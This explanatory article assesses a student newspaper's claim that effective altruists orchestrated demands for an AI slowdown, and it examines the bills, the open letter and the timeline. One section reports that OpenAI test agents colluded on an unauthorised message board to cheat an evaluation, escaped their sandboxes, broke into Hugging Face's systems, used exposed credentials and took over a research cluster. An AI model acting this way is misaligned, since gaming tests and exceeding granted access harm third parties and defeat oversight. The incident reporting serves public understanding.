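# The Stanford Review's allegation that effective altruists coordinated the call for an AI slowdown

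## What the Stanford Review alleged and what would prove it

On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper at Stanford University, accused effective altruists of working together to build public demand for a slowdown of AI development. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and some of them prioritise risks from advanced AI. An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of development at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It could come by law, treaty or agreement among the labs. A person can favour building the means to slow down later without wanting a slowdown today.

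Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION: How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The alleged network includes political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits, advocacy groups, politicians and industry leaders. According to Wang, its members managed to "instrumentalize" three events of the summer: the escape of OpenAI's AI agents from a test environment, after which they reached Hugging Face's systems; the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* from lab employees; and the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The alleged purpose was "consolidating inordinate influence in the ongoing AI safety dialogue".

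Justin Wang appears to be the only author. The stray "and" before the name is most likely a quirk of the site rather than a sign of a missing co-author, because The Stanford Review printed the same "and" before other single names that autumn.

### The newspaper

Peter Thiel and Norman Book founded the Review in 1987, when both were Stanford students. Thiel later co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. According to Wallace and Atallah's *A Brief and Non-Exhaustive History of the Stanford Review*, the founders believed that a partisan few dominated campus discussion and misrepresented a more moderate mainstream. The editors still describe the paper in those terms, promising "alternative views on a wide range of issues" and calling it "Stanford's Independent Newspaper" on its *About Us* page.

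The Review is legally independent of Stanford. A separate nonprofit corporation owns it, and the university does not run it. As of 2017, much of its revenue came from fundraising and alumni. Thiel has given it money and, around that time, met its editors every quarter. The Review has no connection with the Stanford Daily, the older and larger campus paper.

David Sacks, who later served as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, was editor-in-chief of the Stanford Review in February 1994 (Mainero, *Life After the Stanford Review*). In November 2025, almost a year before the Review's article, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires.

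The Stanford Review regularly publishes investigations. The best known of recent years, *INVESTIGATION* (May 2025), concerned alleged Chinese espionage on campus. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, including professors, students and China specialists, most of whom asked for anonymity, according to Allen (2025) in *Spies on Campus*. The Review also sometimes revises its work publicly. On 19 October 2026, ten days before the article on effective altruism, *Updated* (2026) replaced a September investigation of a surrogacy business. In a note, the editors acknowledged "several minor factual and stylistic corrections" and announced new findings, but they did not list which facts they had changed. This record does not settle whether the later article is right, since a student paper with a political outlook can still report a story accurately, but the article's evidence can be checked.

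### The argument in order

From its opening to its passage on the funders of the advocacy group Encode AI, the case that Wang makes runs as follows.

1. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had colluded to escape their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and had gained unauthorised access to real internet infrastructure.
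2. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident in a press release, which made Lieu the first member of Congress to draft legislation in direct response to it.
3. Later the same day Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act.
4. Both men have accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranks second among the contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's.
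5. On 28 July 1,300 employees of the American frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call on the government to slow the "frontier of automated AI development" and the first mass advocacy after the incident.
6. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, and both have ties to EA through personal relationships and money, although they are separate from the labs.
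7. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, since 2015 and spoke at an EA Global conference in San Francisco in 2016.
8. Hedley was a director in 2024 and 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed.
9. Hedley is also a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which has its own EA Forum account and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz.
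10. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, earlier worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, was a "fellow effective altruist".
11. On 22 April Adler gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee that draws most of its funds from Public First, a 501(c)(4) whose own main funder is Anthropic. (A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work, usually without naming its donors.)
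12. Encode AI's published list of financial supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The method differs from that of the 2025 espionage story. Wang links to campaign finance databases, texts of bills, LinkedIn pages, forum accounts, nonprofits' lists of their funders and an archived copy of the Future Fund's website. All of these are public, so a reader can check whether each link supports the sentence it is attached to. The passage on Guidelight includes no interview with Hedley, Adler or anyone else who worked on the letter, and no private document. Its facts are about who knew whom, who paid whom and what happened on which day. To conclude that there was a "premeditated effort", a reader has to infer intention from the order of events and people's associations.

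### Effective altruism and its money

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to that pledge and to the idea of treating charity like a maths problem by asking which causes save the most lives per dollar. The name came later, and Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* dates the formal movement to February 2012, when Ord, MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a 2024 survey of members that Forlini cites, about 70% leaned left and the average age was 32.4.

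Part of the movement used the same arithmetic to shift its focus from malaria nets to AI. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and vastly more if future generations count. If the project costs less than saving 8,000 people by other means, a strict maximiser should fund it. This conclusion depends on the one-in-a-million estimate, which nobody can measure the way a trial measures the effect of a bed net. Critics focus on that weakness, and Techdirt complains that the movement recruited people with global poverty and then turned their attention to AI doom.

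People often make the move gradually. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) follows Mukobi, a Stanford student whose first cause was animal welfare. He found it hard to believe at first that AI could wipe out humanity, but after joining Stanford's EA club he came to see AI alignment, the effort to build human values into AI systems, as "a really, really important thing". Forlini reports that many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI was promising but could also do great harm.

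A few donors pay for a large share of this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder with links to EA, and its money comes mainly from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports work on risks to humanity's survival and gets its money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute as donors to a fellowship that pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI.

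Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. (Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond.) Some of the people who finance warnings about AI have therefore also financed a company that builds it, and critics draw opposite conclusions from this. Super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the AI safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. If Williams is right, effective altruists are unlikely to be directing a campaign to restrain the labs. At the least, one cannot infer from shared funding which policy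 the recipients want.

The FTX connection is older. According to *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account by a former sympathiser, Bankman-Fried had lunch with the philosopher MacAskill in 2012 and took moral guidance from him afterwards. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the Future Fund gave away part of the fortune, much of it to projects on the long-term future. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. MacAskill called the affair "this horrible thing" on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Any mention of FTX money since then has suggested fraud, whatever the recipient did with it. The Future Fund stopped making grants when the exchange failed, more than a year before the period when Wang says Hedley was at Longview.

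### June to October 2026

The dates from 21 to 28 July are those that Wang gives.

- June: Anthropic proposes a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts.
- 9 July: Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay whose authors want a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.
- 21 July: OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the incident.
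- 23 July: Lieu and Obernolte introduce their bills.
- 28 July: Employees of the frontier labs sign *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 30 July: Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US discusses on Nonzero (2026) whether the letter was too small an ask.
- 8 September: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, by the date in Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*.
- 15 September: Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleges that the resignation was part of an organised media strategy.
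- Mid-September: Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic issue warnings about AI, and President Trump rejects an international slowdown, as Forlini reports.
- Mid-September: The Department of War posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".
- 29 October: The Review publishes its investigation.

The first two entries predate the incident. A frontier lab and a group of policy writers had each made a version of the slowdown idea public by 9 July, so the idea did not originate with the events of 21 July. This fits part of Wang's allegation, that people who already wanted a slowdown welcomed the incident as an occasion to call for one. But they had stated their aim openly, and anyone can read about it on Axios, so it is poor evidence of a secret.

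### Four meanings of "coordinated"

Much of the dispute over the article comes from the word "coordinated" in its headline. The word can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the people involved are *linked* by shared employers, funders or a movement. Public records such as tax filings, grant databases, donation records, conference programmes and old job titles can establish this by themselves, and most of the steps about Guidelight and Encode AI are of this type. How strongly a link suggests a secret campaign depends on how much more common such links are inside one than outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the groups in a secret EA campaign would have taken money from EA donors, and that 80% of AI safety groups outside any such campaign have too. Finding such money then multiplies the odds of a secret campaign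 by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. A reader who began by thinking the campaign 10% likely should move to about 11%. The same grant to a farmers' union that suddenly took up AI policy would be much stronger evidence, because farmers' unions rarely get such grants.

The Review's own history is a fair test of this reasoning. Sacks once edited the paper and later made much the same accusation. A writer using the same method could document that connection with a citation for every fact, but it would not be evidence that Sacks had anything to do with the article.

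*Open organising* is a stronger claim, that people worked together on a campaign and said so. The best evidence is the organisers' own statements, such as a list of sponsors, a named contact, or a public account of who drafted a letter and who collected the signatures. The phrase Wang quotes, "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", looks like this kind of evidence. It would be odd if nobody had organised a letter signed by 1,300 employees of rival companies. Trade unions, churches and industry associations routinely organise in the same way. Evidence of open organising would therefore establish coordination in a legitimate sense of the word, but it would not support the accusation of a scheme.

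That accusation alleges a *hidden joint plan*, in which people secretly agreed in advance to use events for a shared end. The article's word "premeditated" implies something like it. Proving such a plan would require messages, drafts, budgets, meeting notes or testimony from participants. The material would have to predate the event in question, involve more than one of the groups, and show that they meant to hide their cooperation from the public. A grant agreement that paid for a particular act at a particular time would be strong evidence.

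The three events call for different evidence. No one alleges that effective altruists made OpenAI's agents break out, so a plan about the incident could only have been a plan to exploit whatever incident came along. If the organisers started drafting the letter after 21 July, they were reacting to news, and the letter itself was not premeditated. An earlier start would mean that the incident did not give them the idea, but to support the article, they would need to have had the letter ready and held it back until something frightening happened. Dated drafts could show that. A person who resigns chooses the day, so the relevant evidence about the resignation is who knew beforehand, who helped with the announcement, and whether they hid their part.

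Speed alone is weak evidence of coordination. Two days is very little time to write a bill from scratch, but congressional offices keep drafts for years, and Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one. People with similar views also tend to act at the same time when they hear the same news, so an investigator can't tell from timing alone whether they agreed to act together. People who coordinate in secret try not to leave public records, so a lack of leaked messages doesn't clear anyone, but it leaves the claim unproved and the burden of proof on the accuser.

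Research on astroturfing helps clarify the word "hidden". Scholars of political communication use the term for campaigns in which a sponsor organises the participants but presents them as ordinary citizens acting on their own. Honest campaigns also have money, paid staff, shared talking points and careful timing, so these do not make a campaign astroturf. Astroturfing deceives people about who is speaking and who prompted them to speak. Typical signs are invented identities, undisclosed payments to supposed volunteers, and near-identical messages from accounts that pretend to be unconnected. An open letter from real employees that names its supporting organisations differs considerably from that pattern. But concealment can be partial. A campaign can name its organisers without naming its largest donor, and US law lets a 501(c)(4) do so. A useful question is whether the organisers withheld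 a fact that would have changed how a reasonable reader took the message.

The last claim is *decisive effect*, meaning that support for a slowdown would have been much weaker without the network's work. To test this, researchers would compare current support with the support that would have existed anyway. They can't measure that second level directly, but they can estimate it from polls taken before the campaign, opinion in places the campaign did not reach, legislators' own accounts of why they acted, and people who reached the same view with no connection to the network.

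*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers some evidence of the last kind, though it argues against a different theory, that AI companies stir up fear for their own profit. It cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey came two years before the incident, the letter and the resignation, so those events can't have influenced the answers. But the answers are a limited guide to the missing number, because a researcher can fear extinction and still oppose a slowdown, and some of the 1,580 may have encountered the idea through work that EA donors funded.

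Whether a campaign had a decisive effect is also a separate question from whether it had a hidden plan, since an open campaign that prominently names its donors might change public opinion across a country and a secret one might persuade nobody.

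## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the two House bills

The events that Wang describes began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent (a copy of a model that carries out actions on a computer) received a program with a known weakness and had to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, though they could install software through an internal server.

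On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke into its production systems to look for them.

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged a break-in earlier that week. The company determined from more than 17,000 logged events that an autonomous system of agents had carried it out, but didn't know whose model they ran on. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and was still checking whether the agents had accessed partner or customer data.

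OpenAI added on 28 July that its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. By then the company knew that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken limited private data. The agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

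An outside investigation appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigation covered mostly 7 to 13 July, OpenAI could redact the text, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000.

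Most of the trouble came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but some had read the benchmark's paper and expected the automatic scorer to reject strings obtained this way. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer.

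Wang writes that on 21 July the companies disclosed that "over 1,200" agents had "colluded" to escape their sandboxes. That number was not in the July disclosure. It became public five weeks later and counts the agents on the message board. "Colluded" is a reasonable word for what they did there, and the trade press used it too, but they colluded to cheat, as in SC Media UK's headline *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Wang is partly right about the escape, since agents did share methods for getting online. But a reader of the article could picture 1,200 agents planning a breakout, whereas the investigators describe agents stuck on impossible questions and looking for a way to pass.

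### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu's office posted applies only to companies that sell access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

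Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include loss of control of an AI system, and cases in which a system interferes with a shutdown order, hides from monitoring, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.

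After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate measures, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but asking would not suspend the order. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

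The draft does not limit the training of new models, so it would do little to slow AI development in the sense Wang's article discusses. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, writes of ordering "a slowdown", but this means having the owner of a model already in operation throttle or restrict it before resorting to a shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a backer of the bill, even presented it as a way to speed up, saying that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster".

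The draft also fits the July incident poorly. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents were taking a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside another company's servers, and the draft does define red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But someone who wrote the bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in would probably have addressed such an obvious gap.

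Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that it had to get "across the finish line this year", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants a vote before the new Congress begins.

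### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, is longer and closer to ordinary industry regulation. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its demands grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and would tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
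- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

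Unlike Lieu's bill, this one could stop development. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last at most 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing one would require a new finding. The power is therefore suited to emergencies involving particular models. It would be a poor way to hold back the whole industry for years, because the government would have to show again every three months that each model was dangerous.

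Other parts of the bill favour developers. It would bar states from imposing new rules on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The text mostly supports her claim, though a sponsor has reasons to make it whatever the bill does.

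The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September.

Lieu's and Obernolte's bills do not fit together, which makes coordination between the two sponsors less likely. Lieu would give emergency powers to Homeland Security, while Obernolte would give them to Commerce. According to the summary from Trahan's office, section 8 of Obernolte's bill would be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A shutdown order under Lieu's bill could easily conflict with that clause. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the proposal that Obernolte and Trahan had published earlier as "a very different plan to address similar concerns". Outside groups could still have coordinated, since a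 campaign can support rival bills in the hope that one passes.

### What was ready before 21 July

Wang's argument from timing depends on the two-day gap between OpenAI's disclosure and the bills. The article calls Lieu the first member of Congress "to have drafted legislation in direct response" to the incident. However, the drafts are time-stamped, and a fuller set of dates supports a different account.

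- 4 June: Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members publish a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic's two most powerful models go offline.
- June: Moran introduces a bill on the reporting of AI incidents.
- 11–12 July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 13 July, 1:07 p.m.: The time stamp on the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act.
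- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part.
- 22 July, 10:56 a.m.: The time stamp on the posted text of the FRONTIER Act.
- 23 July: Members introduce both bills.

Lieu's draft existed three days before the public knew of any break-in and a week before OpenAI itself knew that its models were responsible. The claim that Lieu drafted the bill in response to the incident is therefore wrong. This was not hard to discover. David Ramel pointed out the sequence on 24 July in Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), three months before the Review's article. (The magazine's headline has its own mistake, since Lieu and Moran had a draft before the disclosures but introduced the bill after them.)

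Lieu has given another reason for the bill that fits the date of the draft better. In June the government concluded that the safeguards on Anthropic's models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, and it turned to export law because it had no better tool. The draft came a month later. Lieu argued in August that Washington had been forced to improvise "with a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". Anthropic is also the donor that Wang uses to tie Lieu to the alleged network, so by Lieu's account Anthropic's own models helped prompt a bill that would put the company under a federal off switch.

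The FRONTIER Act has an even longer public history. Its sponsors took it from the June discussion draft, and Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of that larger proposal. The same six members backed both. The June draft ran to 269 pages and already included reporting duties and compulsory outside audits for frontier developers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a law firm's analysis by Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026). The members had published the draft to collect comments, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained at the time. Wang calls the FRONTIER Act an "amended version", which could wrongly suggest that Obernolte hurriedly revised an existing bill.

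The July text is stamped the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors had time to make late changes. One would look for them in Section 8, which contains the emergency power. If the June draft lacked that power, the incident may have helped prompt its addition. Comparing the two drafts would show whether the power was new in July.

The sponsors did use the incident to argue for bills that they already had. The press release for the Kill Switch Act, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites it in the same paragraph as the Anthropic shutdown. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also cited it in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

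The endorsements in Lieu's release suggest the same order of events. Leaders or staff of five advocacy groups contributed statements, and none of them mentions OpenAI's agents or Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Lieu and Moran for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question", which doesn't fit a statement written two days after such a crisis. The most likely explanation is that the groups had seen the bill and written their praise before 21 July. That would be evidence that the sponsors and AI safety groups cooperated, and did so openly, since all five groups put their names to the praise.

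### Policy windows and the two-day gap

Political scientists have a standard explanation for bills that appear just after a shock. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy to explain why Washington suddenly takes up some proposals after ignoring them for years. He argued that three things develop largely independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists refine, and the political mood. A proposal has a chance of being taken up when the three come together.

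Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. A change of government or a disaster can open one. Windows close quickly as attention moves on, so people who start drafting a proposal after the event usually miss them. The people who succeed, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have spent years developing a solution and looking for a problem to attach it to. They may be legislators, lobbyists, academics or civil servants. For example, a plane crash can speed the adoption of a safety rule that engineers drafted long before, which doesn't imply that the engineers wanted the crash.

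A hidden joint plan would also produce a bill within two days, so the gap doesn't show whether there was such a plan. Neither does the existence of an earlier draft. Someone who believes in the plan could accept every date in the list above and reply that a bill written in advance is what "premeditated" means. That reply has some force. The time stamp shows that Lieu didn't write the bill because of the incident, but it doesn't show whether anyone had privately agreed to wait for an incident.

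People holding a bill back for a suitable disaster would have had a finished text and a reason to keep quiet about it. Obernolte and Trahan published theirs in June and asked for comments. Lieu's posted draft was ten days old when the bill reached the House, a normal interval for collecting a co-sponsor and some endorsements. Lieu and Moran may have chosen 23 July because of the news, or they may have already planned the date. Emails between their offices about scheduling would show which, but choosing the date because of the news would only show good publicity sense.

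A gap this short could also occur by chance. Before 21 July, the members behind these two bills had released AI proposals on at least two dates, 4 June and another day that month. An unrelated event on a random day from 2 June to 20 July would have had about a one in eight chance of falling on one of those dates or in the two days before it, since the two three-day windows cover 6 of the 49 days. The estimate is crude, and including the other members of the House and the whole Senate would raise it. At that rate, a two-day gap is mildly interesting, and it could have a far more innocent explanation than a plot, since everyone in Congress had read the same news.

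### Who made the incident public

Wang puts these events under the heading "The Making of an AI Safety Crisis". The article does not accuse effective altruists of causing the break-in, and the record would not support that accusation. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own tools and disclosed it before anyone had identified the attacker, and OpenAI then identified itself as the source.

OpenAI lists its own training and testing decisions as the causes. The company had trained agents in ways that sometimes rewarded cheating, and it ran the tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who handled a related security problem in July. Few companies would admit such failures to help someone else's campaign. OpenAI also backs the super PACs that attack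 AI safety groups, so it is an unlikely partner in a scheme by those groups.

The incident also led OpenAI to pause part of the training of its newest models before Congress had acted on either bill. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

The alarm also did not depend on effective altruists to spread. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish more. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was following the matter, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including Google and Anthropic, signed a letter in the last week of August warning of AI-powered cyberattacks.

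People with links to effective altruism did help shape what the public knows about the incident. Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three outside investigators, depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, and the investigators' report includes the count of 1,200 agents that Wang repeats. Another investigator argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. EA Forum staff reposted the piece with the author's permission. These effective altruists drew attention to an incident that supports their view of AI, but they did so publicly and under their own names. OpenAI, which had invited the investigators and given them the transcripts, also called the incident a "warning shot" in its own report the same week.

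## The Pacing the Frontier letter and the groups that helped organise it

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published an open letter to the US government. As Wang says, two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, and some of the ties to effective altruism that Wang attributes to them are real. Wang also presents the letter as a demand for a slowdown, but the signatories did not ask the government to slow anything down.

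### What the signatories requested

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems take over building their successors, their abilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. The letter's signatories therefore ask the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

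Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. Each still gains by racing if the other slows down, and falls behind if it slows down alone. Unless each can check what the other is doing, both will probably race.

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, suggested what the tools might be, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Diplomats would need to design a treaty that both the United States and China had reasons to sign, and the two governments would need to discuss it. Engineers would need to build verification technology. For example, if a treaty banned training runs above a certain size until safety tests had reached some standard, each country would want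 a way to detect larger runs in the other. This work would not slow down any lab by itself.

Wang describes the letter as "calling on the government to slow down the 'frontier of automated AI development'". The inner quotation is accurate, but Wang changed the words before it. The signatories wanted help developing tools that would make a slowdown possible, and any slowdown would come later, if at all.

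Wang was not the first to make this mistake. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report that the Los Angeles station republished, begins by saying that staff "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development, and gives their actual request in the next sentence. A student reporter could have picked up the misreading from a national broadcaster, so it is weak evidence that Wang acted in bad faith.

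Other journalists were more careful. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which also backed Lieu's bill, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) made the same point on the day of publication, crediting NBC News. Both articles had been online for three months when Wang's appeared.

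Wang could reply that the distinction is thin, because people mostly ask for a way to slow AI development when they expect to use it. Some signatories plainly did expect to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon become urgent. Astral Codex Ten, which favours a coordinated slowdown, welcomed the letter partly because it made the idea something people can propose without seeming extreme.

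Other people signed for narrower reasons. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know "whether or when" a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Vie McCoy, another OpenAI employee, signed but said "I'm not in favor of stopping". The organisers needed a text that both Gao and McCoy could accept, so they left out the question on which the two disagree.

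The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the letter was skilfully drafted. It separates preparing to intervene from intervening, and it uses "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause" or "shutdown", so people could sign without believing that the time for a slowdown had come. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that takes a much harder line on AI, disliked these choices and called "pace" a "weasel" word. Soares wanted the signatories to write that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

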